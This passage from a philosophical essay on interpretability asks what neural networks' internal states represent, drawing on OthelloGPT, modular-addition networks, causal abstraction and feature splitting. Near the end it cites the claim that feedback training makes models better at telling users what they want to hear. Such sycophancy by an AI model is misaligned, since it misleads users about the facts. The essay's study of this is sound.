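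Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by adding a direction to its activations. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square. They counted as errors both the moves the network predicted that were illegal on the edited board and the legal moves it missed. Without intervention, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, and the older, non-linear method reduced it to 0.12. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

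Those error rates alone don't show that "mine" is a better label than "black", because in any one position, turning "yours" into "mine" is the same as changing the disc's colour. Comparing positions where different players are about to move can distinguish the two labels. Adding a direction that stands for "mine" should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, while adding one that stands for "black" should make it black every time. One direction for each square is enough to read and alter the board whichever player is about to move, which supports "mine". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of the network that gather information from earlier moves, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

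The rules of the game also support the same label. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that to find the legal moves, a player only needs to know which discs are theirs and which are the opponent's. In Shea's terms, a correlation with "mine" directly explains how the network finds legal moves, whereas a correlation with "black" explains it only if we add whose turn it is. The choice between these labels resembles the choice between position and brightness in Shea's robot example.

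Later studies have mostly supported the claim that the network represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and could recover the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network has often found the legal moves before a probe can read the whole board correctly.

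How the network uses the feature rules out "black" as its content, but doesn't settle whether the feature means "belongs to the player about to move" or "can form one end of a trapped row", because both descriptions apply to the same discs in every game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for each square ignores the distinction between squares and colours. The network may therefore represent "my disc on E3" by combining a vehicle for "mine" with one for "E3", rather than using a separate vehicle for the whole. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules so that the same list of moves leads to different boards, which lets researchers separate information about the board from information about the moves.

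Nanda and colleagues take the Othello case as a warning against projecting our own categories onto a network. They imagine a model of gravity with a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and they suggest that the more natural description may be "in the eye of the beholder". But the Othello case gives some reason to think otherwise, because the network's processing gave researchers a reason to stop describing the board in black and white, as people naturally do. Similarly, if the later layers of the gravity model divided by the neuron's activity to calculate the force, that would support describing the neuron as representing distance squared.

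### What the tests can miss

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe experiments in which a property that a network uses is hard to find in its activations. They trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs. One answer was a simple linear function of the inputs and the other a complicated, non-linear one. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even for new inputs, and it computed both answers from its last hidden layer in the same way.

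The easy property accounted for over half of the variation in that layer's activity and the hard one for only about 5%, even though both answers mattered equally to what the network did. Most units responded to the easy property. Even units that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who labelled them by their strongest response would label them wrongly or, at best, incompletely.

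Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A common method checks whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. By this measure, a network that computed both an easy and a hard property closely resembled one that computed only the easy property, and was very different from one that computed only the hard property. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

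The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and whatever a network learns first accounts for more of its activity. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap shrank. Networks can also compute a non-linear property in more ways, so its representation is spread across more dimensions and varies from one network to another.

Causal interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for strong signals. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention can overwhelm other contributions to the output and make one mechanism look like the only one. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, since behaviour the known representations can't explain shows something is missing.

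Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simplified version can only add numbers from 0 to 99. To encrypt a number, we add a secret key and keep the last two digits. With the key 37, the number 20 becomes 57. With the key 85, the number 15 becomes 100, which we shorten to 00. A machine then adds 57 and 00 to get 57. To decrypt this result, we add the two keys to get 122, keep the last two digits, and subtract 22 from 57. This gives 35, the sum of 20 and 15. If we choose new keys at random each time, nobody who looks only at the machine's states can tell that it has added 20 and 15. Real schemes can carry out any algebraic computation on encrypted data.

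Lampinen and colleagues use encryption to show that a system can compute systematically with states that have no readable structure, so a state can have a role in a computation even if every ordinary probe fails. They don't suggest that brains or networks work like this, and they note that the technique is usually too slow to be practical.

In the encryption example, the machine in the middle never uses the keys, and it would do the same thing to 57 if the key were 40 and the original number were 17. Its first state therefore stands for 20 only because of how someone encrypted the number and how they will decrypt the result. Similarly, whether part of the locust's neuron added or multiplied depended on the parts around it. If we want to know what a state in the middle of a network is about, tracing an intervention's effects only to the next layer may not be enough.

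### Do Marr's levels help to combine the results?

Two proposals from 2024 use Marr's levels to organise interpretability research. *Multilevel interpretability of artificial neural networks* (He et al.) sorts methods for studying brains and artificial networks by whether they address a system's behaviour and the function it computes, its algorithm and representations, or its implementation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas et al.) argues that interpretability researchers face problems that cognitive neuroscientists have already struggled with, and can borrow their ways of building explanations.

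This advice is useful because it discourages researchers from treating a list of active neurons as an account of the algorithm, or a good test score as evidence of how the network achieved it. But researchers could start using "computational level" as another name for behaviour and stop asking Marr's question about why a function suits its task, which much of the explanation in the Othello case relied on.

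Even when findings at different levels agree, we need a principle that connects them to conclude what a representation is *about*. The findings happen to agree in the Othello network. The rules explain why it is worth tracking whose disc is on each square, the algorithm uses that information to find legal moves, and the network's activations contain directions that carry it. Shea's theory offers a principle to connect these findings, that a state represents whatever most directly explains how the system succeeds at its task. Someone who accepted Egan's view could agree with every finding and still treat "mine", as a label for one of these directions, as a helpful gloss.

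Sorting the results by level helps even less when they disagree. The label "business" describes what activates a feature, and the label "war" describes the feature's effects. Both concern the feature's place in a procedure, so the disagreement is within the algorithmic level. To resolve it, we would have to know what purpose the feature's effects serve. In Othello, the rules define a legal move. But a language model is trained to predict the next word, and either label could describe something that helps it do that.

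## Does a trained network run one algorithm or several?

The label "mine" fits the Othello network better than "black" because of how the network finds legal moves. Such an argument works only if there is a fact about which procedure a network follows. Researchers have studied this most closely in small networks that add numbers on a clock face, a task simple enough that they can write out every step of a proposed procedure and compare it with the network.

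### Adding on a clock face

A five-hour shift that starts at 9 ends at 2. This is modular addition, in which the count starts again whenever it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock's modulus is 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a modulus of 59. Each network receives two tokens, which stand for numbers from 0 to 58, and has to choose the token for their sum. After training, the vectors for the tokens often lie around a circle, like the hours on a dial but in a different order. In one circle, 0 and 1 were 17 places apart.

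Earlier work led by Neel Nanda had found a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, which adds angles. Measured clockwise from 12, the 9 is at 270 degrees and the 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 2 o'clock is at 60 degrees. A network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it needs a trigonometric identity. If the first coordinate points towards 12 and the second towards 3, the 9 is at (0, −1) and the 5 is at about (−0.87, 0.5). The coordinates of the sum are then

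cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*u* + *v*) = sin *u* cos *v* + cos *u* sin *v* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87,

which is where the 2 is. This involves multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, and a network's attention mechanism can do that.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The midpoint between the 9 and the 5 is at about (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre to the rim, at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The sum 11 + 3 also comes to 2, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the dial, at 30 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 60 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

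A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs together. In a simplified version that Zhong and colleagues describe, the network turns a midpoint (*x*, *y*) into

(|*x*| − |*y*|, (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2).

For 9 and 5, this gives about (0.18, 0.35), at an angle of 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is 2. The networks examined combine absolute values in a similar but more complicated way.

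The Pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint for 9 + 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint for 10 + 4, although one sum is 12 and the other is 2. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some come close. The weakness shows up in the score that each procedure gives to a candidate answer *c* for the numbers *a* and *b*, where *w* is the angle from one number to the next:

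Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

9 + 5 and 7 + 7 both give the answer 2, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 1 for 7 + 7, so the score for 9 + 5 is half as high.

### Telling the procedures apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both added perfectly, and the researchers took two measurements to find out how.

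One test was whether the same small change to either number's vector has the same effect on a score. It should in the Pizza procedure, where only the average of the two vectors matters. In the Clock procedure, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. A second test measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on distance) to 1 (it doesn't depend on distance at all).

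| Measure | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry between the two inputs | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Irrelevance of distance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Procedure the result suggests | Clock | Pizza |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

That network needed more than one circle. With a single circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles it got 91.4%. The circles arrange the numbers in different orders, so numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another. A network can therefore run several procedures in the sense that it runs copies of the same one side by side. Zhong and colleagues also think some networks use the Clock on some circles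 and the Pizza on others.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks did neither. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circles, and the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. This suggests that whether circles appear depends a good deal on how the network is trained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, but that may be true only of the networks people have chosen to write about.

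### The sum or the halfway point?

The states between input and output seem to represent different things in the two procedures. The Clock's intermediate state for 9 + 5 is the position of 2 on the rim, the same as for 11 + 3 and 1 + 1, so it seems to stand for the sum. The Pizza's intermediate state points towards 7 o'clock for 9 + 5 and towards 1 o'clock for 11 + 3, so it seems to stand for the number halfway between the inputs. Its distance from the centre shows how far apart the inputs are.

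The same fault would affect the two algorithms differently. If a fault moved the Clock's state forward by one hour, the network would output 3. If it moved the Pizza's state forward by one hour, the halfway point would be 8 instead of 7, and the network would output 4. A sufficiently powerful probe could usually recover the sum from either state, so recovering it wouldn't tell us whether the state represents the sum or the halfway point.

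### One procedure after all?

In 2025, two papers argued that these networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, compares the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem in modular arithmetic into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 share no factors, an hour on the clock can be identified by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. For 9 + 5 = 14, both remainders are 2. The hours that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and only 2 also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2.

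This exact method doesn't work for 59 because 59 is prime. But McCracken and colleagues found that a typical neuron in the first layer responds in waves as either input increases, and is active for a set of answers separated by equal steps. If a neuron's wave goes through 17 cycles over the 59 numbers, for example, the steps are 7, so a neuron that responds most to the answer 20 also responds strongly to 13 and 27. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets. The network adds up their contributions and outputs the answer with the most support.

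They call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which is roughly what they found over a wide range of moduli. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can explore a road network in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. That December, several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that networks with standard attention and those with constant attention learn the same procedure, even at the level of their representations.

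Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one supposedly a Clock and the other a Pizza. In each, they took a group of neurons with the same frequency and plotted the total input these neurons received for every possible sum. If the Clock's attention had already added the angles, the points should have formed a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, which is the shape produced by adding or averaging points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, also with a modulus of 59, and concluded that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

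They found that networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side were different at this stage. The first layer kept the two angles separate, forming a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, and the early state for 9 + 5 seems to stand for both the 9 and the 5. Adding the two positions would turn the doughnut into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all these networks as following different routes from the same doughnut to a final circle of answers.

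The paper's appendix gives some reason for caution. Networks with standard and constant attention differed on the symmetry measure, and one table rates the difference as "very strong", although neither of the older measures could sort every network correctly. The paper also reports that a few neurons in the standard networks respond to the sum of the angles, as the Clock predicts. A reasonable reading is that the standard networks mostly use the halfway point but also use the Clock a little.

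If so, the earlier interpretation was mistaken, not just a different way of describing the same states. For 9 + 5, a state that people took to stand for 2 is closer to standing for 7. The output tests were good evidence that the two networks differ, but much weaker evidence about what their intermediate states represent.

### Which grain of algorithm matters?

McCracken and colleagues place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level. That seems wrong, because a description at that level would cover what the network computes, modular addition, and why this suits its task. Their account describes how the network finds the answer, so it belongs at the algorithmic level, though at a coarser grain than the Clock or the Pizza. As McClamrock pointed out, a system can have more than one algorithmic level.

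The content assigned to the neurons depends on how detailed the description is. On the coarse description, an active neuron represents something like "the answer is close to 13, 20 or 27", while on the Pizza description, a group of neurons together represents the halfway point.

The coarse description applies to far more networks and explains how many frequencies they learn. But it doesn't explain why a network with one circle fails for numbers nearly opposite each other on it, since that failure depends on averaging. If we had to use one level of description to determine what every representation is about, we would lose one of these explanations.

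I don't think we have to choose between the two descriptions, at least in this case. They assign their contents to different vehicles, a neuron and a group of neurons, so both can be right. A coarse description may also leave out some states. Both road-exploring programs have a state that stands for the places still to visit, but perhaps only one has a state that stands for where in memory to find the next place. The second content belongs to a finer description and doesn't compete with the first.

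Cases are harder when two algorithms give the *same* vehicle different contents. To know whether this happens, we need to define what it takes for a network to run an algorithm.

### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, offers such a definition. Suppose an alignment map translates a network's states into values of an algorithm's variables. We could change something in the network, let it run, and translate the result. Or we could translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes lead to the same result for every permitted change:

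*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, *ω*(*i*) is the matching change to the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's.

One of their examples is a small network that receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, then whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both results are the same. The network has two hidden units for each pair of inputs. One subtracts the second input from the first, the other does the reverse, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units are 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. The alignment map translates equal values as "match" and unequal values as "no match".

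For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the last pair doesn't, so the algorithm outputs 0. The network outputs a number above 0, which the map translates as 0. We then change the last pair's hidden units to (0, 0), the values they would have if the last two inputs matched. The network's output becomes 0, which the map translates as 1. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets the answer for the last pair to "match". Both answers are then the same, so the algorithm outputs 1, which agrees with the network's translated output. If their outputs agree for all such changes, the network runs the algorithm.

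This is a much stricter requirement than getting the same outputs. An earlier paper on the framework, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), presents it partly as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. A theory of content could also use it, since the hidden units now have a definite role in a procedure.

But the equation is easier to satisfy than it looks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. It has no variable for whether the last pair matches, but the two variables it has are enough to determine this. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is 1, the last pair must match too. A one-to-one translation can therefore turn the circuit's states into those of the original algorithm, including the missing variable.

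Does the circuit have a state about the last pair? The original description has one variable for the first pair and another for the final answer, and the translated description combines them to recover a variable for the last pair. The two descriptions differ over what counts as a single change. Changing the answer for the first pair while keeping the answer for the last pair fixed is one change in the translated description, but it requires changing two of the circuit's own variables at once.

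*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. A stricter criterion, constructive abstraction, requires us to divide the network's parts into separate blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm, plus one for anything left over. The translated circuit fails this test unless we first redefine its variables. Researchers who study real networks usually allow this, because information is often spread across many neurons.

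### A map from any network to any algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser restrictions on alignment maps could let in too many claims about what a system represents. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restrictions at all, any network has an alignment map to any algorithm for its task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
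- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can use that pattern to identify the input and assign the values the algorithm's variables would have. When we change one of those variables, the map can select activations that make the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm would then give. The map therefore does much of the computing itself, as a powerful probe can. This revives Searle's claim about the wall and the word processor, in a form that holds even under interventions.

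Sutter and colleagues tried to find a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They used a score called interchange intervention accuracy. To calculate it, researchers replace part of a network's state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, make the matching change in the algorithm, and count how often the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

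The first task was like the matching problem above, but with four short lists of numbers instead of four digits. With linear maps, the scores for two proposed algorithms fell sharply in the network's last hidden layer, as an earlier study had found. This drop could suggest that the layer no longer held the intermediate answers in a usable form. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. With the most complicated maps, they exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

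For the second task, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, and only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained versions of all four, and the match was worse after training for the two smallest.

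The untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so these results go beyond what the theorem covers. They make it hard to believe that a perfect score shows what a state represents. If it did, a network with random weights would have a state that represents the order of the names in a sentence, even though the network can't use that information.

In practice, a third algorithm for the matching problem, which simply copied the first list, scored only about 50%, even with a non-linear map. The researchers think a larger map would have done better.

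### Counting explanations

The problem has sources other than non-linear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check nearly every explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into those that count as 0 and 1. This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. When they instead began with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might run them, they found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

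Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to about four functions, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues couldn't check every explanation of a much larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

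There is less disagreement about content than these alarming totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network could easily have two groups of neurons that do the same job, and then both explanations would be right about what the neurons represent. The hundreds of interpretations that a single circuit can have are more troubling, because they give different contents to the same neurons.

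Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are. Like the three-voltage gate, it computes OR if we group 1 with 2, and AND if we group 1 with 0. We can sometimes rule out one reading because it erases a distinction that later neurons depend on. But if other neurons carry the same information, both readings may remain possible.

In this example, though, an obvious third reading is that the neuron represents *how many* inputs are on. The other two readings each ignore part of that information. Méloux and colleagues considered only interpretations with two values, so some of the conflicts they found, though not necessarily all, may arise because two values are too few to describe what a neuron represents.

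### Feature splitting

The same problem arises for vehicles. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder have to decide in advance how many features it can find. Williams and colleagues describe how changing settings like this leads the autoencoder to find more or fewer features, at a finer or coarser grain, and how nothing in the method determines which set is right. This is known as feature splitting.

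Suppose a small autoencoder trained on a model's activations finds one feature that is active for all dogs, and a larger one finds separate features for terriers, spaniels and greyhounds. We could say that the model has one vehicle that stands for dogs, or several that stand for breeds. We can't tell which is right from the text that activates the features, since every terrier is a dog.

The three breed features are one vehicle if the later layers respond to all of them in the same way, and separate vehicles if the layers respond differently to each. Some layers may respond to all three alike while others distinguish them, perhaps using the general feature to choose the word "bark" and the breed features to describe a dog's coat. In that case the model has both kinds of vehicle, one nested in the other, and the two autoencoders do not conflict.

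Williams and colleagues say that researchers often see feature splitting as a problem because they assume a network has one true set of features. Biologists don't make this assumption about organisms. They explain a neuron's behavior by its ion channels and a brain region's behavior by its neurons, without treating either way of dividing the organism as the only real one.

### Restricting the maps

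Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't hold for linear maps, so the most obvious way to avoid their result is to allow only those, as most researchers already do. In the largest Pythia model, the score for a linear map also rose during training at about the same time as the model's performance, as a good measure should.

Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but admit they can't justify it. There is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

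*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can produce false matches by connecting causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm. In one task, a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that only rotate the activations failed to find meaningful representations when a task needed a more flexible map, but allowing more flexibility made spurious connections more likely.

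A less arbitrary limit would allow only maps that make distinctions the network's later layers respond to. This resembles Heemskerk's limit on content, and it would exclude a map that has to compute the order of the names for an untrained model. But it wouldn't remove the many interpretations of the XOR network, because those maps are already very simple and only divide a neuron's activity into high and low.

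### Testing on new cases

A map that only memorises its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its score was low. This is a good reason to reject the map, because an algorithm that finds the right person in a sentence should work whatever the names are.

The maps for the matching problem did well on held-out inputs, even in the untrained network, so the new cases have to differ from the original data more than held-out data usually does. Some tasks also have no new cases to test. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and XOR has four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

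Testing the same inputs under abnormal conditions can still help researchers tell which algorithm a network uses. A network with all its circles adds perfectly whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, but the two algorithms behave differently once researchers remove most of the circles. This is close to Shea's point that real vehicles lead us to expect particular patterns of error. The method works well for comparing two explicit hypotheses, but much less well for ruling out thousands that nobody has spelled out.

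### Accepting more than one

Another response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation might be good enough if it helps us predict or control a network. They compare this to mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help much, since it seems odd to reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron.

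Williams and colleagues' pluralism about decomposition fits modular addition as well as feature splitting. A researcher needs the coarse description to learn how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, and the fine one to predict which sums a damaged network gets wrong.

The idea that differing explanations answer different questions fits the XOR network less well, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose the same. All of their explanations are meant to show how one network computes one function in terms of logic gates, so when two of them give different contents to the same neuron, we can't say that they answer different questions.

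When two readings of a neuron both seem to work, a finer content, such as the number of inputs that are on, sometimes explains why. If there isn't one, several algorithms may meet Shea's requirement that a system really follow an algorithm. He could then say that the neuron's content is indeterminate, as he does for the robot's charger. That is easy to accept for a network with six hidden neurons, but it would be more worrying in a large model if a state could be read as either "this claim is false" or "people rarely say this", because only the first reading would help anyone tell whether the model was lying.

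## Are a language model's features about text or about the world?

A state in a language model might be about text, if it stands for "people rarely say this", or about whatever a claim describes, if it stands for "this claim is false". Many models learn from text alone, receive text and produce text, so it isn't obvious how they could have states of the second kind. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it can't connect the signal with coconuts, and Bender and Koller concluded that it doesn't know what the message means.

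### Four contents for a bridge feature

Suppose researchers find a feature, in the vehicle sense, that is active when a model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge. It could stand for the words, the topic of the passage, or the bridge itself. It could also push the model towards certain outputs, like an instruction to mention the bridge. Shea distinguishes descriptive from directive representations, and in this last case the feature would be directive. The model's output could satisfy the instruction or not, but the instruction couldn't be true or false.

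| Candidate content | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The words "Golden Gate Bridge" | The feature is active on a review of a pub with that name, and silent on "the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay" |
| The topic of the passage | It is active on that description, and on French and Japanese passages about the bridge, but silent on the pub |
| The bridge | When the facts about the bridge differ from what people write about it, the feature helps the model only if it matches the facts |
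| A push towards certain outputs | It is active just before the model mentions the bridge, whatever the input was about, and silent if the passage is about the bridge but the next words aren't |

A record of when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active could show whether it is about the words or the topic, but not whether it is about the topic or the bridge itself, because a text-only model encounters the bridge only through text about it. No observation would show whether the feature is about "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "the thing people call the Golden Gate Bridge" as long as people keep using the name for the same bridge.

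The candidates also differ in how they could be wrong. Williams and colleagues repeat David Chalmers's point that calling a state a "feature" leaves unclear whether it stands for an object, a property or a whole fact. A state that means "this passage is about the bridge" can be wrong on its own, but one that only refers to the bridge, as a name does, can be wrong only once the model combines it with something else, such as a colour.

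### What counts as the model's task?

To choose between the topic and the bridge, we need to know what the model has to get right. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Many then train it further on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

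Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that pre-training and training on human feedback give a model different tasks. Pre-training reinforces likely continuations whether or not they are true. Human raters reject some answers *because* they are false, so the truth of the model's answers partly explains its later behaviour.

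Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", which correctly predicts what people write but is no longer true. Similarly, if workers secretly painted the Golden Gate Bridge green overnight, "orange" would still be the most likely word for its colour.

| The model's task | When "orange" is a success | What the feature then seems to be about |
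|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | People usually write "orange" here | The words or the topic |
| Earning reward in later training | The reward model, which imitates the raters, scores "orange" highly | The bridge, if approval depends on the facts |
| Doing what designers and users want | The bridge is orange and the user wants to know its colour | The bridge |

The middle row is the most difficult. According to a popular myth, painters work from one end of the bridge to the other and then start again. Raters who believed the myth would reward a model for repeating it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe this stage of training as making models better at "telling users what they want to hear". Williams has a good case when raters know the facts or look them up, since they then approve of an answer because it is true. When raters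 are wrong, the training history supports reading the feature as about "what people believe about the bridge" at least as well as reading it as about the truth.

Appealing to the designers' intentions makes it easier, perhaps too easy, to give the model a task that concerns the world, because designers could have those intentions before training had made any of the model's states sensitive to the facts. Users want different things. A novelist who asks for a scene in which the bridge collapses wants a convincing scene rather than a true one. If each user's wishes set the task, the feature's content might change from one conversation to the next.

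Knowing a model's overall task isn't enough to determine what its intermediate states represent. Herrmann and Levinstein criticise the inference from "it only predicts text" to "it doesn't track the truth". Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet people track the truth, partly because doing so helped them reproduce. In a similar example from Williams, a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography might first represent the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from them. But it could also predict the next token by relying directly on which words tend to go together.

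### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where looking up symbols just leads to more symbols. A language model's vectors seem to be in the same position, since they are related to each other but have no obvious connection with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that adding pictures or a database of facts wouldn't help by itself, because we would then have to explain how the pictures or the database came to be about anything.

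Their own solution has two conditions, both familiar from theories of animal representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information.

A text-only model can meet the information condition indirectly, because people see the bridge and write about it, and the model learns from their writing. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only through what others say, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of the model's states depends on other people, but they deny that anyone has to *interpret* the states for them to have meaning.

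Williams sees a serious difficulty here. People often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "bridge" is weak evidence of whether a bridge is nearby. The indirect link is more plausible for lasting facts. Across many famous bridges, the colour a model associates with each one probably varies with its actual colour.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human feedback to meet the selection condition. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from ultimate functions that it fulfils by predicting them, such as giving true answers. A model can have such a function and still make many mistakes.

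They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone is sometimes enough, because a model can predict text from less stored information if it keeps track of what the text describes. For example, a body of text might mention the distances between every pair of 100 cities. That makes 4,950 distances, but a model could calculate them all from 200 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each city. Training might therefore favour states that track where the cities are.

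The same pressure could lead a model trained on a consistent series of novels about an imaginary country to develop an equally economical map of it. So economy gives us a reason to expect a map, but the map is connected to real cities because their positions explain why the texts agree with each other.

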